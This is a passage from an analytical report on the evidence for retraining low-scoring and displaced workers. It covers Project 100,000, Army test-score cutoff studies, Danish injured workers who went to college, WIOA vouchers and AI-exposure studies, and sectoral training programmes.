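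The best-known defence of the project comes from Tom Sticht, an adult-education consultant who interviewed McNamara about it in 1985. In *McNamara's Moron Corps*, Sticht (2012) argues that the men "done good after all". About 85 percent performed well in training and on the job, and a similar share completed their service with honour. Before they joined, 46 percent had been unemployed, but about 20 years after their service more than 80 percent had jobs, and they earned well above the poverty line for a family of four.

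Warne called the project a "spectacular failure" in a 2020 book. He now finds the outcome mixed and agrees that most of the men served satisfactorily. But he concludes that the project disproved McNamara's belief that good teaching could make up for low scores. In his view, people with IQs of 81 to 92 can mostly be trained only for relatively low-skill work, and even in those jobs they take years to match their colleagues, if they ever do.

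Sticht disagrees with Laurence and Ramsberger less about the facts than about what to compare the men with. His employment rate of over 80 percent is consistent with their unemployment rate of 16 percent. Sticht compares the men's employment with their own record at about age 20, but almost any group of men is more likely to have steady work at 40 than at 20. He adds that the veterans' pay grew faster than that of non-veterans, but pay that starts lower can easily grow faster and still remain behind. He also measures the men's military performance against an expected failure rate of 100 percent, because the services had previously excluded them all. The services had excluded low scorers because a larger share of them failed, so 100 percent was never a realistic expectation.

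Sticht says that 97 percent of the men served without criminal or lesser disciplinary action, but this figure looks wrong. In the official figures that Warne reports, 3 percent faced a court-martial and about 13 percent more received minor punishments, so Sticht seems to have counted only courts-martial.

Warne's conclusion about skilled work also goes further than his evidence. It rests on small studies such as the airframe course, on high failure rates in some demanding courses, and on the services' decision to keep low scorers out of such courses. If few men got the chance to learn a skilled job, the small number who did one is weak evidence of what the rest could learn. On the other hand, Laurence and Ramsberger suspect that officials monitored the project mainly to prove McNamara right. If so, supervisors may have been under pressure to rate the men too kindly, although many of the reports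 were unflattering.

The records support the conclusion that most men around the 13th percentile could do ordinary jobs acceptably after ordinary training. This is evidence against the view that such people can't be retrained for anything, but it doesn't show that they could be retrained for technical or professional work.

### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

A later study, published in 1998 by the economist Joshua Angrist, gave better evidence on cause. It compared low-scoring applicants from the late 1970s, whom the military had let in because of the scoring error, with similar applicants from the early 1980s, whom it turned away after correcting the formula. Service seemed to lower later earnings by around 1,000 dollars a year in 2018 prices. The two groups entered the labour market at different times, which may account for some of the difference.

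Greenberg, Gudgeon and colleagues (2022), in *Army Service in the All-Volunteer Era*, found gains instead. They linked the records of everyone who applied to the Army between 1990 and 2011 with federal tax data. The Army rarely accepts people who score below the 31st percentile, and often pays enlistment bonuses only to those at the 50th or above. People who score 30 and 31 are nearly identical, so any jump in later earnings between them should come from the Army's rule. The economists used each person's first score because applicants who fall short can retake the test.

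Crossing the lower cutoff raised the chance of enlisting by only 10 percentage points, since many people above it did not join and some below it got in on a later attempt. The economists therefore calculated

effect of serving = jump in average earnings at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share who enlist

If average earnings jump by about $425 a year at the 31st percentile and the enlistment rate jumps by 10 percentage points, then serving raises earnings by about $4,250 a year for the people whose enlistment depended on the rule.

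Over the 19 years after men applied, military service raised their average earnings by 4,255 dollars a year at the lower test-score cutoff and 4,379 at the higher one, where average earnings were around 25,000 and 28,000 dollars. As a share of earnings, the gain was no smaller for the lower scorers.

Much of the earnings gain, however, was Army pay. In the first three years, those who enlisted at the lower cutoff earned about 11,000 dollars a year more than they otherwise would have. In years 11 to 19, the gain was about 2,200 dollars a year at the lower cutoff, which is not clearly different from zero, and 4,100 dollars at the higher one. Service made no difference to long-run employment at either cutoff.

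The effect on earnings differed greatly by race. In those later years, Black applicants gained about 5,500 dollars a year at the lower cutoff and 15,000 at the higher. White applicants had an apparent loss of about 2,800 at the lower cutoff and an apparent gain of about 4,100 at the higher, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. At the lower cutoff, white applicants who served were also nearly 9 percentage points less likely to be employed. Black and white soldiers of the same rank and length of service get the same basic pay, but as civilians, Black applicants would have earned 8,000 to 12,000 dollars a year less than white applicants with the same score. Greenberg and colleagues found that longer service and better Army pay explain only part of the difference. Black veterans also moved into better-paid industries and public-sector jobs.

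This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't fix what a person earns. People with the same score can have very different careers depending on their employer. But the study measures the combined effect of steady work, health care, help with college fees and other parts of service, so it can't isolate the effect of the training. Service raised the chance of ever attending college by 15 percentage points at the lower cutoff, but raised the chance of completing a bachelor's degree by only 3.4 points. The economists estimate that the extra degrees account for about $650 a year of the earnings gain.

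These men and women also differed from the Project 100,000 recruits. The lower cutoff is equivalent to an IQ of about 93, above the top of Category IV. Angrist's low scorers, who seem to have lost by serving, were more like the Project 100,000 recruits. Greenberg and colleagues think this difference may help explain why the two studies disagree, along with better education benefits and other changes in the Army since the 1970s.

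### Recruits and mid-career workers

Recruits differ from displaced workers in ways that matter at almost every step towards a new job. They did not have to notice a market signal, find a course or persuade an employer to hire them, because the military made those decisions. Almost half of the Project 100,000 men had no job to give up, so they lost no pay by training. Recruits also couldn't easily quit, which must have kept many in courses that a civilian would have dropped.

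The military is unusually good for studying the learning step of reskilling because the services removed most of the other obstacles. Men with low scores still needed more repeats, knew less at the end, and in some jobs stayed behind for years. Fees and lost wages can't explain these differences, but poor schooling could, since it left many of the men reading five years behind their grade.

The military results are much less informative about age, because nearly all the recruits were young. A 45-year-old clerk has 25 years of working habits and knowledge, some of which may carry over to a new job. Most clerks would also score well above the 13th percentile. A closer civilian comparison would be a worker with low scores who loses a warehouse job and trains as a cook, and the military results are fairly encouraging for that worker.

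### Test scores and success in training generally

Psychologists have studied the same question across thousands of civilian workers. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 when test scores don't predict how well someone does and 1 when they predict it perfectly. In an influential 1998 summary of 85 years of research, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability had a correlation of 0.56 with success in job training and 0.51 with performance on the job. The correlation with performance ranged from 0.58 in professional and managerial jobs to 0.23 in unskilled ones. That fits the military's experience that low scorers did best in simple jobs.

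These figures are larger than the raw correlations. Firms have performance records only for the people they hired, who tend to be more alike than the applicants were, and a test looks less useful when everyone has similar scores. Researchers correct for this by raising the correlation. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues argued that the usual correction was much too large for studies that tested people already in the job, which are the most common kind. They revised the estimated correlation with job performance to 0.31. Some psychologists have defended the older method. In 2024 Sackett and another group of colleagues looked only at studies from this century and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

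The last column of the table uses these correlations to estimate the share of people with an IQ of 85, one standard deviation below average, who would still perform better than the average person. This assumes that scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve.

| Outcome and source | Correlation | Share of people with an IQ of 85 who beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Success in training, Schmidt and Hunter | 0.56 | 25% |
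| Job performance, Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 28% |
| Job performance, Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 37% |
| Job performance, studies since 2000 | 0.22 | 41% |

Even on the oldest and highest estimate, a quarter of people with an IQ of 85 would do better than average in training, compared with half if test scores did not matter.

Sackett and colleagues revised the figure for job performance but not the one for training. The training figure relies on a similar correction, so it may also be too high. A revision would probably lower it less, because training studies more often test people before they start, which makes the correction easier to justify.

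The correlation between test scores and training results also depends on how much time trainees get. Most courses give everyone the same number of weeks, so differences in learning speed become differences in achievement. If an employer instead let each person continue until they reached the required standard, grades would vary less, and slower learners would mostly just cost more to train. The Navy came close to doing this with its 30 airframe trainees, and a fifth of them still failed.

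## Denmark: injured workers who went back to college

The US military gave men with low test scores short courses, mostly for simple jobs. Denmark has paid for much longer retraining, including bachelor's degrees for carpenters, electricians and welders who can no longer do their trade after an accident. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) found that higher education moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs that paid 25 percent more than their old ones. This is the best evidence that ambitious retraining can work for people who have spent years in another job. But most of the injured workers who qualified for a degree did not start one.

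### How an injury resembles automation

Danish employers must report work accidents, and the body that handles the claims estimates how much earning capacity each worker has lost. Humlum and colleagues studied 14,481 accidents that left full-time workers with lasting physical injuries. The typical injured worker was a 43-year-old man with vocational training. Earnings fell by about 40 percent and stayed at that level. Danes who lost their jobs in mass layoffs earned 16 percent less at first and only 4 percent less ten years later.

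A back injury takes away much of the value of a builder's manual skills, roughly as a machine can for a whole trade, but he can reason as well as before. This ability to reason seems to be what made college worthwhile, since the few workers whose accidents caused lasting brain damage did not go back to study.

Injured workers differ from workers displaced by automation, mostly in ways that make injury the easier case for retraining. An injured carpenter knows at once that he can't continue in his trade, whereas most German workers underestimated how many of their tasks machines could do. He also can't move to another manual job, as a displaced worker often can, so his alternative to a degree is disability benefits rather than a slightly lower wage. His trade also still exists. A building designer who understands carpentry is useful as long as builders employ carpenters, but perhaps less so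 once machines do the work.

According to Chicago Booth's *Reskilling Programs Help Injured Workers and Their Partners*, Humlum thinks the lessons extend to workers whom AI suddenly displaces. One of his own results suggests that this depends on whether the degree leads to work they can still do. Danish nursing assistants could enter nursing degrees, but after an accident they were only slightly more likely to enroll than similar care workers without that right, and they earned no more afterwards. Nursing is also physically demanding, so their injuries still made the work difficult. A displaced clerk would likewise gain little from a degree that leads to office work AI can also do.

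### Carpenters and landscape gardeners

People who go to college after an accident probably differ from those who don't in ambition, health and ability, so comparing the two groups would not show what the degree did. Humlum and colleagues instead used the fact that some Danish vocational certificates give direct entry to a degree and others don't. A certificate in carpentry gives direct entry to a bachelor's programme in construction architecture. A certificate in landscape gardening takes about as long to earn, but a gardener must complete three years of high school before starting any degree. Welders also have direct entry to college, while blacksmiths don't.

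Danes choose their trade at about 16, and the average accident happens 27 years later, so hardly anyone can have chosen a trade with a later injury in mind. The economists gave more weight to workers without direct entry to college who resembled those with it in age, pay, schooling, type of job and severity of injury. Any difference in how the two groups fare after an accident is therefore probably due to the entry rule.

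The comparison works only if workers with direct entry to college were not more able to begin with. In the appendix, Humlum and colleagues report school grades at 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.8 for workers with direct entry and 51.8 for the weighted group without it. In mathematics, the averages were 54.6 and 53.9. Before weighting, workers without direct entry had mathematics grades about five points lower than those with it, but the main results barely changed with much simpler weights, based only on hospital treatment and public-sector employment. The two groups also had similar earnings after minor injuries, which led no one to retrain. Their earnings were similar among workers over 55 too, who did not enrol whether or not they had direct entry.

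As in the study of Army applicants on either side of a test cutoff, the economists divided the gap in earnings between the groups by the gap in the share who enrolled. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) put both gaps at around 10 percent ten years after the accident, with earnings measured as a share of pay before it. That gives an effect of about 100 percent, meaning that workers whom the rule moved into college earned more than they otherwise would have by an average of about their full former pay.

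### What the degree changed

The estimates imply that without direct entry, all of the workers whom the rule moved into college would have ended up on disability benefits, which is why the effect is so large. Instead, about 80 percent of them ended up in work, and the ones with jobs earned 25 percent more than before the accident. Average earnings across the whole group, including those without jobs, were therefore about the same as before the accident (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

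The 25 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because it has a wide margin of error, from about 6 to 44 percent, and pay usually rises over a decade anyway. Similar workers who had no accident earned 21 percent more by the end of the same period. Retraining therefore returned the injured men to roughly where they would have been without the accident, with a lifetime income about 1 percent lower. Their new occupations pay well on average, but the men started at the bottom, earning about as much as new graduates seven years younger.

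Two thirds of the degree study was in the same broad field as the worker's old job, compared with 6 percent if workers had chosen fields at random. More than 80 percent of those who enrolled finished, the same rate as Danish students generally. Almost nobody took short courses. In the podcast *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (2025), from Chicago Booth Review, Humlum says workers seem either to "go big" or not to retrain at all.

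Tuition and income support cost about 70,000 dollars per worker, and the government got back four times that amount in taxes and saved benefits. The return depends on what the worker would otherwise have cost the state, and Humlum notes that it would be smaller where disability benefits are less generous. He does not recommend sending healthy carpenters to college. They would gain little or nothing over a lifetime, because they would give up several years' pay to leave a job they could have kept, and the state would lose money.

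### Who went to college

Humlum and colleagues described the injured workers whose enrollment depended on direct entry by subtracting from the whole group those who enrolled without it and those who had it but did not enroll. The table covers workers in craft trades.

| | Enrol only with direct entry | Enrol either way | Do not enrol either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of injured workers | 9.1% | 5.7% | 85.2% |
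| Average age | 31 | 32 | 44 |
| Estimated loss of earning capacity | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| School grades, all subjects | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| School grades, mathematics | 63 | 72 | 54 |
| Parents with higher education | 22% | 23% | 15% |

About 15 percent of injured workers with direct entry go to college, compared with about 6 percent of those without it. The entry rule therefore keeps out three in five of the people who would otherwise go to college. These people had good grades, and a lack of ability can't explain why they stayed out, since similar workers with the right certificate enrolled and mostly graduated.

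The pattern by earlier schooling is similar. After an accident, vocational workers with direct entry to higher education took on about three and a half times as much of it as vocational workers without direct entry, and more than five times as much as people who had only finished primary school, which ends at ninth grade. Ability may explain part of the gap with the primary-school group, but that group also has no right to enter a degree program.

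The 16-point gap in grades is at least one and a half standard deviations, which puts the average person who enrolled in roughly the top tenth of injured craft workers. Age does not explain the gap, because everyone in the comparison was in their early thirties or younger. Denmark has these grades only for people who left school after 2002. The average of 65 for people who went to college because of direct entry is imprecise, and the true figure could be in the low fifties. The grades of those who would have enrolled anyway are much more certain.

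So direct entry mainly helped people who had done well at school but gone into a trade anyway. Humlum and colleagues could not tell whether it would help a carpenter with poor grades, because too few workers had grade records to estimate the gain separately for strong and weak pupils. The high completion rate doesn't show that it would, since workers who expected to fail probably didn't apply.

The table also raises a doubt about the size of the effect. It implies that everyone who enrolled because of the rule would otherwise have ended up on disability benefits, which is surprising because their injuries were relatively mild. The calculation attributes the whole earnings gap to these people, who were a tenth of the workers. If some workers who never enrolled stayed in the labour market partly because they knew they could study later, part of the gap comes from them, and the gain from the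 degree is smaller. Humlum and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and find no sign of it in their checks, but those checks mostly cover people who had no reason to study.

### Effects on health and on partners

Humlum and Plato (2025), in *Reskilling and Resilience*, used the same entry rule to study the health of about 4,000 injured men in craft trades and of their partners. Although the injuries were physical, 10 to 15 percent of the men started taking antidepressants because of them. Direct entry to college reduced that share, and Humlum and Plato estimate that retraining prevented one case of depression for every two or three men who took it up. The benefit was largest in the first four years, while the men were studying and before their earnings rose, and it mostly faded once they were working. One explanation is that having something to do, or better prospects, helped more than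 the money did.

The men's partners benefited by as much, and for longer. About 7 percent of partners started taking antidepressants when the injured man had no direct entry to college, compared with about 2 percent when he did. Partners of men without direct entry also worked less, yet were more likely than other women to stay in the relationship. When men had direct entry, their partners kept up their working hours and separations became slightly more common. Humlum and Plato think some women had felt obliged to stay with a man who depended on them.

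Men without direct entry were also 5 percentage points more likely to still be taking opioids years later. There was no effect on deaths, because the accidents had not raised mortality. Humlum and Plato value the benefits to health and to partners' earnings at $224,000 per retrained worker, on top of $270,000 in extra earnings for the worker.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. If the 5-point difference among partners came entirely from the 11 percent of men who went to college because of the rule, nearly half of those men's partners would otherwise have started taking antidepressants, compared with 7 percent among partners of all men without direct entry. It seems more likely that the option of studying reassured some couples who never used it, or that chance enlarged the difference. Prescriptions are also an imperfect measure of depression.

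### Why most did not enrol

Their injuries gave these workers a very clear signal to change occupation. Tuition was free, and while they studied they could claim 19,000 kroner a month (about 2,700 dollars), the same amount as disability benefit. But about 85 percent of those eligible for direct entry did not enroll.

A four-year degree makes little sense for someone who retires in five years, and almost nobody over 50 enrolled. According to *Rebuilding careers* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, about 30 percent of workers in their twenties and thirties went back to college, but only 7 percent of those in their forties did. Humlum and colleagues think more people in their forties should enrol, since a 45-year-old who finishes a degree at 49 still has about 16 years to use it. They estimate that public spending on retraining would pay for itself for about a third of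 workers aged 40 to 50, and that lifetime income in this age group would be highest if 39 percent enrolled. A worker on the verge of enrolling gives up about 75,000 dollars by staying out.

That estimate is uncertain because the people whom the rule moved into college were 31 on average, so the economists had to extrapolate to older workers. They assumed that, among people equally inclined to enrol, a year of work after the degree brings the same gain at any age before retirement. If people in their forties learn more slowly, or employers are less willing to hire them as beginners, fewer than a third should enrol. The margins of error are also wide, especially for the workers' own gains.

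Several obstacles to enrolling have little to do with learning. Counsellors and caseworkers told Humlum and colleagues that older workers often don't know they could study. Cutting the journey to the nearest suitable college by an hour would raise enrolment by about 3 percentage points. Full income support goes only to workers who can't continue in their old line of work and have a realistic chance of a lasting job after retraining. Anyone else gets the ordinary student grant, which is a third as much.

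The Danish welfare state also weakens the financial incentive to retrain. Higher taxes and lost benefits take away about 68 percent of the extra earnings, so a worker who earns 100 dollars more keeps 32. Market advocates could fairly blame the state for this and for the entry rule, an official barrier much like the occupational licences that Thierer wants to remove. But removing the rule would not have been enough by itself. Few 31-year-old men with injured backs could pay for four years of college, and private lenders and employers have little reason to pay for them when most of the gain goes to the government.

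Danes who lost their jobs in mass layoffs are closer to the workers the market argument describes. Their tuition was free too, but they enrolled in degrees far less often than injured workers did. Humlum and colleagues suspect this is partly because they lacked the income support that injured workers received. Another reason is that most laid-off workers recovered much of their pay without a degree. The economists estimate that the workers for whom retraining would pay off, mainly people from manual jobs who stay unemployed for a year or more, account for about 16 percent of what mass layoffs cost the Danish government. The share ranges from 4 to 22 percent depending on how they define manual jobs and long unemployment.

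## American public retraining programmes and who gains from them

In the United States, a displaced worker who asks for public help may get a retraining voucher worth about 2,500 dollars, if a caseworker approves. The Danish government, by comparison, spent about 70,000 dollars on retraining each injured worker who went to college. Most of the American money comes through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which Congress passed in 2014. The act's job centres keep records on millions of people. These records are the largest body of evidence on American retraining, but they contain no test scores.

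### Who gets a voucher

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) pays for job search help, which almost anyone can get, and for training, which is more restricted. Its Adult programme gives priority to people on low incomes, and its Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have been laid off. Julian Jacobs, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that about 500,000 people a year take part in these two programmes and about 200,000 of them receive training vouchers, at a total cost of about 500 million dollars. He notes that the federal government spends fifty times as much on Pell grants, which help undergraduates pay for college.

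The vouchers resemble a market in that trainees choose a course and colleges and private schools compete for them, but someone else pays, so trainees have no price to weigh against the benefit. A caseworker must first agree that they should train. They then choose among roughly 75,000 courses from 7,000 approved providers, on websites that rarely let them compare results. The kind of training they get also depends on where they live. In the early years of the law that preceded WIOA, the share of trainees in classroom courses ranged from 14 percent in one state to 96 percent in another.

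The courses do respond to one market signal, vacancies. Employers always seem to need nursing assistants, so job centres train a lot of them. Jacobs cites research by the economist David Deming and colleagues, who found that about 40 percent of trainees prepare for such low-wage support jobs. The most common of these jobs pay less than $25,000 a year. An occupation can have many vacancies because people keep leaving it, and a trainee can't see that from a vacancy count alone.

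Most people who train under WIOA could not have bought a course themselves, although the programme arguably doesn't test the market argument. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, each covering one person's period in the programme. They classed 63 percent of trainees as low-income, against 20 percent of other participants. Trainees were also younger, with a median age of 30 against 39, and slightly less educated. Only about 5 percent of the records involved any training, because they include everyone who came for help with finding work.

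### What the randomised trials found

Researchers can keep differences between people who sign up for training and people who don't from distorting their results by offering training to some applicants at random and following all of them. They tested WIOA's two immediate predecessors this way in national trials.

Between 1987 and 1992, economists ran a trial that followed more than 20,000 applicants to programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act, a Reagan-era law that paid for short courses for poor and disadvantaged people. Jacobs (2025) reports in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* that participants saw no significant improvement in employment or earnings. That is a little harsh, since the economists reported modest gains for adults, though none for young people.

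The second trial, the WIA Gold Standard evaluation, covered WIOA's predecessor, the Workforce Investment Act. One group of job seekers could get everything the programme offered, including money for training, while others could get only the cheaper services. One-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings. Access to training money added no measurable gain in the first 30 months, although Jacobs calls the evidence inconclusive. Thirty months is also a short time to recover the pay lost during a course.

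Neither trial singled out people whose jobs machines had taken over.

### Gains for workers from exposed jobs

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.9 million periods of training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and its predecessor from 2012 to 2024, and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations with low AI exposure had large earnings gains throughout. For those from highly exposed occupations, the gain rose from about 1,000 dollars a quarter before 2020 to about 3,000 by 2022–2024. Another version of the summary gives these figures as 900 and 2,900. Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to new courses in skills that complement AI.

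In the first version of their study, published in August 2025, Hyman and colleagues scored each occupation by how well machine learning could do its tasks, and called the upper half highly exposed. According to Harvard Gazette (2025), the most common highly exposed jobs among trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, while movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers had low exposure. The researchers paired each trainee with someone who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad type of occupation with similar exposure, and resembled the trainee in age, sex, schooling and location. They did not match people on past pay, but the two groups had earned about the same beforehand, which supports the comparison.

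In that version, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned about 1,470 dollars a quarter more than their matches, or around 14 percent more. Their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of trainees from low-exposure jobs. The result that drew attention was that trainees who aimed at AI-intensive work, meaning occupations with high exposure scores, gained only 1,039 dollars a quarter, 29 percent less than the average for trainees from highly exposed jobs.

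The revised summary drops the 29 percent figure and describes a trend instead of one average for all years. The advice to workers has changed less. Both versions suggest that people gained more by moving away from exposed work than by moving further into it. Both also allow for exceptions. In the first version, people from between a quarter and two fifths of occupations tended to earn more after moving to more exposed work. Legal occupations, which were mostly paralegals, ranked highest.

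The estimated gains may be too large. At the pay levels in the August data, 3,000 dollars a quarter would be a rise of about 27 percent. That matches some of the best and most selective training programmes in the country, though the vouchers buy fairly cheap courses. The randomised trial of the same system also found no gain from training. Hyman and colleagues suggest that employers were desperate for staff after the pandemic and took a certificate as a sign that an unusual applicant could do the job. If so, the gains would shrink when hiring slows.

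Selection may also account for part of the gains. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions about who may train add an element of chance, which makes the comparison fairer. But caseworkers are supposed to pick people who will benefit, and in Jacobs's account of a typical visit, the job centre tests a worker's reading, mathematics and aptitude before suggesting a course. If caseworkers send better scorers to train, a former cashier who trained may be more able than one with the same age, schooling and pay record who did not, and some of the effect of that ability will be mistaken for an effect of the course.

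The August estimates also cover only about one in fifteen periods of training, because few local offices record occupations. They are limited to people who had earnings in every quarter studied, though adding people who were out of work barely changed the results.

### Why Google DeepMind's study looks so different

Jacobs and Canedy reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same system. They scored each person from −1 to 1, with equal weight on the change in pay and on whether the new job was less routine. The typical score was close to zero. About 27 percent of people went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Where people did better, the improvement was mostly in pay. They conclude that WIOA works as a second chance for people in difficulty and rarely moves them into jobs safe from automation.

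Much of the disagreement comes from whom they counted. Ninety-five percent of their records belong to people who received no training, and help with a CV should not be expected to move people into very different occupations. Among trainees, 39 percent moved to work with less routine mental content and 29 percent to work with less routine manual content, compared with around 22 percent of people without training. Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight. The 39 percent figure is nearly double the rate for people without training, but others moved to more routine work, so the average job became only a little less routine.

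The two studies also measure different threats. Jacobs and Canedy looked at whether jobs were routine, because they were studying the computers and machines of the past, while Hyman and colleagues looked at how much of a job AI could do. Truck driving was the most common occupation after training in the DeepMind data, at 16 percent of trainees. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver has moved to a job that a language model can do much less of, but the new job may involve more routine manual work.

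The measured gain also depends on what the new wage is compared with. Suppose a cashier normally earns 6,000 dollars a quarter, but her hours are cut and she earns 3,000 a quarter in the months before she enrols. A year later she is back at 6,000. Jacobs and Canedy's score rises, although she has only recovered. Economists call the fall in earnings before training an Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. If her match under Hyman and colleagues' method had the same dip and recovery, they would estimate no effect from training. Their estimates are therefore less prone to this error, unless trainees' dips were more temporary than their matches'.

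The comparison group may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about recent years. Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of people with a positive score fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023, while the gains Hyman and colleagues measured were growing. The Jacobs and Canedy share mostly describes untrained people, whose real pay did badly in those years, so trainees' gains relative to them could grow even as the share fell.

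Finally, the trainees were different. The typical trainee in the DeepMind data for 2023 seems to have earned about 2,600 dollars a quarter before enrolling, judging by the gap Jacobs and Canedy report. The average in Hyman and colleagues' August sample was about 10,000 dollars a quarter, also in 2010 prices. Training could help people with steady work histories change occupation, as Hyman and colleagues found, but mostly help poorer people get back into a job.

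Neither study provides much evidence about ability. People with no educational credential were as likely to have a positive score as people who had finished high school, and better-educated people were less likely to have one. But someone who starts on very low pay is almost bound to improve, so this doesn't show that people with little schooling learn new work as easily. Jacobs and Canedy could also score only about 1 percent of the records, all for people who had found work again.

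### Programmes that train for one industry

Some American programmes have clearly raised earnings in randomised trials. Economists call them sectoral programmes because each trains people for one or a few industries where local employers are hiring. Typically, a nonprofit asks employers which skills they need, teaches those skills along with habits such as punctuality, helps trainees earn a certificate, places them in jobs, and stays in touch afterwards. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations with 6,465 participants. The table gives its figures for the three evaluations with long follow-ups.

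| Programme | Jobs it trained people for | Length | Gain in earnings in year 2 | Latest measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up (ages 18 to 24) | Computing, business and finance | 6 months of classes, then a 6-month internship | 39% | 34% in year 5 |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | Health care, including nursing | 1 to 3 years | None, as most were still studying | 15% in year 11 |
| WorkAdvance, four providers | Computing, transport, manufacturing, health care, environmental clean-up | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% in year 6 |

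People earned more mainly because they got better jobs, as the programmes did little to raise the employment rate after the first few years. The choice of industry therefore mattered a great deal. Per Scholas, a WorkAdvance provider in New York, trained people for computing jobs and raised their earnings by 26 percent in the second year. St. Nicks Alliance, also in New York, trained people for pest control and environmental clean-up. Those jobs paid about the same as the ones they would otherwise have had, so the training did not raise their earnings. The provider's experience also mattered, as Per Scholas had run such courses for years.

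Training seems to have been essential. Two of the WorkAdvance providers at first placed about half their participants straight into jobs, hoping they would learn at work. Staff were disappointed with the results and largely dropped the approach. Later participants, nearly all of whom trained first, seem to have gained more, though the difference could be due to chance or to the providers' growing experience.

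Katz and colleagues suggest why the market doesn't supply such courses by itself. An employer who teaches a skill that is useful across an industry may lose the trained worker to a competitor, so every employer has reason to teach too little. Workers could pay instead, but few people on low pay can borrow for a course whose value they can't judge. This is a reason for public or charitable funding even where the market signal is strong and the worker is willing.

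### Whom the programmes turn away

All these programmes screen applicants. WorkAdvance providers required reading and mathematics at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, depending on the job, which is roughly what American schools expect of children aged 11 to 16. Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Interviews and information sessions also tested applicants' motivation. The typical recruit to the military's Project 100,000, who read at the level of an 11- or 12-year-old, would have been borderline for the least demanding courses and well below the standard for the others.

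On average, only one in five applicants to WorkAdvance was eligible and qualified, according to *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* (Tessler, Bangser and colleagues, 2014), a report for MDRC, the nonprofit research organisation that ran the trial. Some applicants were rejected for reasons other than low ability, since the programme was meant for people on low incomes and providers also turned away those too well qualified to benefit. Staff rejected few people on personal judgement. Most of those who did not enrol either withdrew or missed the required score, and some who withdrew may have expected to fail.

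A quarter of the people admitted had a criminal conviction, and more than a third had been out of work for at least seven months. Yet almost all had finished high school, and over half had some college education. Only about 12 percent of those who started a course dropped out within six months.

WorkAdvance raised earnings for applicants who had adequate reading and mathematics and enough drive to finish the admission process. Screening can't by itself explain the gains, because MDRC drew lots among applicants who had already passed, so those it turned away at that stage were as well prepared as those it admitted. The trial provides no evidence about other applicants.

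Limited evidence suggests that selection matters. Year Up, which Katz and colleagues single out for its extensive screening, produced the largest gains. In its review *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs*, J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, lists screening for basic skills and motivation among the features of the most effective programmes. But Year Up also offered internships at large companies and targeted well-paid jobs, which may also explain its gains. Measuring the effect of screening would require randomly admitting some applicants from below the cutoff, which none of the four evaluations did.

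Katz and colleagues suggest that screening makes high-wage employers more willing to consider people without the usual background, because the programme in effect vouches for them. If a programme lowered its standards, employers might trust its graduates less, which would make it harder for even those who had learned the work well to get hired.

Training people below the cutoff might still be worthwhile even if they gained less. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that WorkAdvance cost between 5,200 and 6,700 dollars per participant and raised annual earnings by about 2,000 dollars in the second and third years. At that rate, the extra earnings cover the cost in roughly three years. If people below the cutoff gained half as much, it would take about six years, and the gains in the trial lasted at least that long.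 If they also needed twice the teaching, it would take about twelve. A programme could therefore admit weaker applicants and still pay off, provided that they learn the work and the job lasts.

Expanding programmes has proved difficult even when standards were not lowered. Katz and colleagues describe three later trials of health care programmes in which participants had no detectable gains after three years. They attribute this mainly to the control groups getting nearly as much training elsewhere and to the low pay of the jobs involved.

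### Proposals for redesign

Jacobs and Canedy say their results describe WIOA as it is, not retraining in general. They want governments to put more money into apprenticeships and courses designed with employers, since 71 percent of people in each had a positive score, compared with 58 percent of people who got no training. Only about 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24 involved an apprenticeship. But employers choose their apprentices, so some of the apprentices' advantage may come from that selection. Short "job readiness" courses, which teach people how to look for and keep a job rather than a new occupation, did even better, at 73 percent. Jacobs and Canedy accept that their data can't settle cause and effect, and call for experiments.

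For people who can't pass the screen, Katz and colleagues describe a proposal by Dan Bloom and Cynthia Miller of MDRC. Applicants would begin in a youth programme or a subsidised job, build up their basic skills, and then move on to a sectoral course. Project Quest already did something similar by keeping students longer if they needed to improve their reading and mathematics. Its students earned less than the control group at first but more from the third year on, and were still ahead eleven years after they applied. Project Quest had its own entry requirements, so these results don't prove that extra time would be enough for everyone, but they suggest that weak basic skills at the start need not rule out a skilled job.

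In his essay on the retraining challenge, Jacobs also suggests that AI companies could help produce much more detailed forecasts of which jobs will shrink, and that training providers could experiment with new ways of teaching. Nearly 80 percent of WIOA training is entirely in person and only 7 percent is entirely online, which shuts out people who live far from a college. Jacobs acknowledges that online teaching has disappointed before. Past forecasts of which jobs machines would take have also disappointed.

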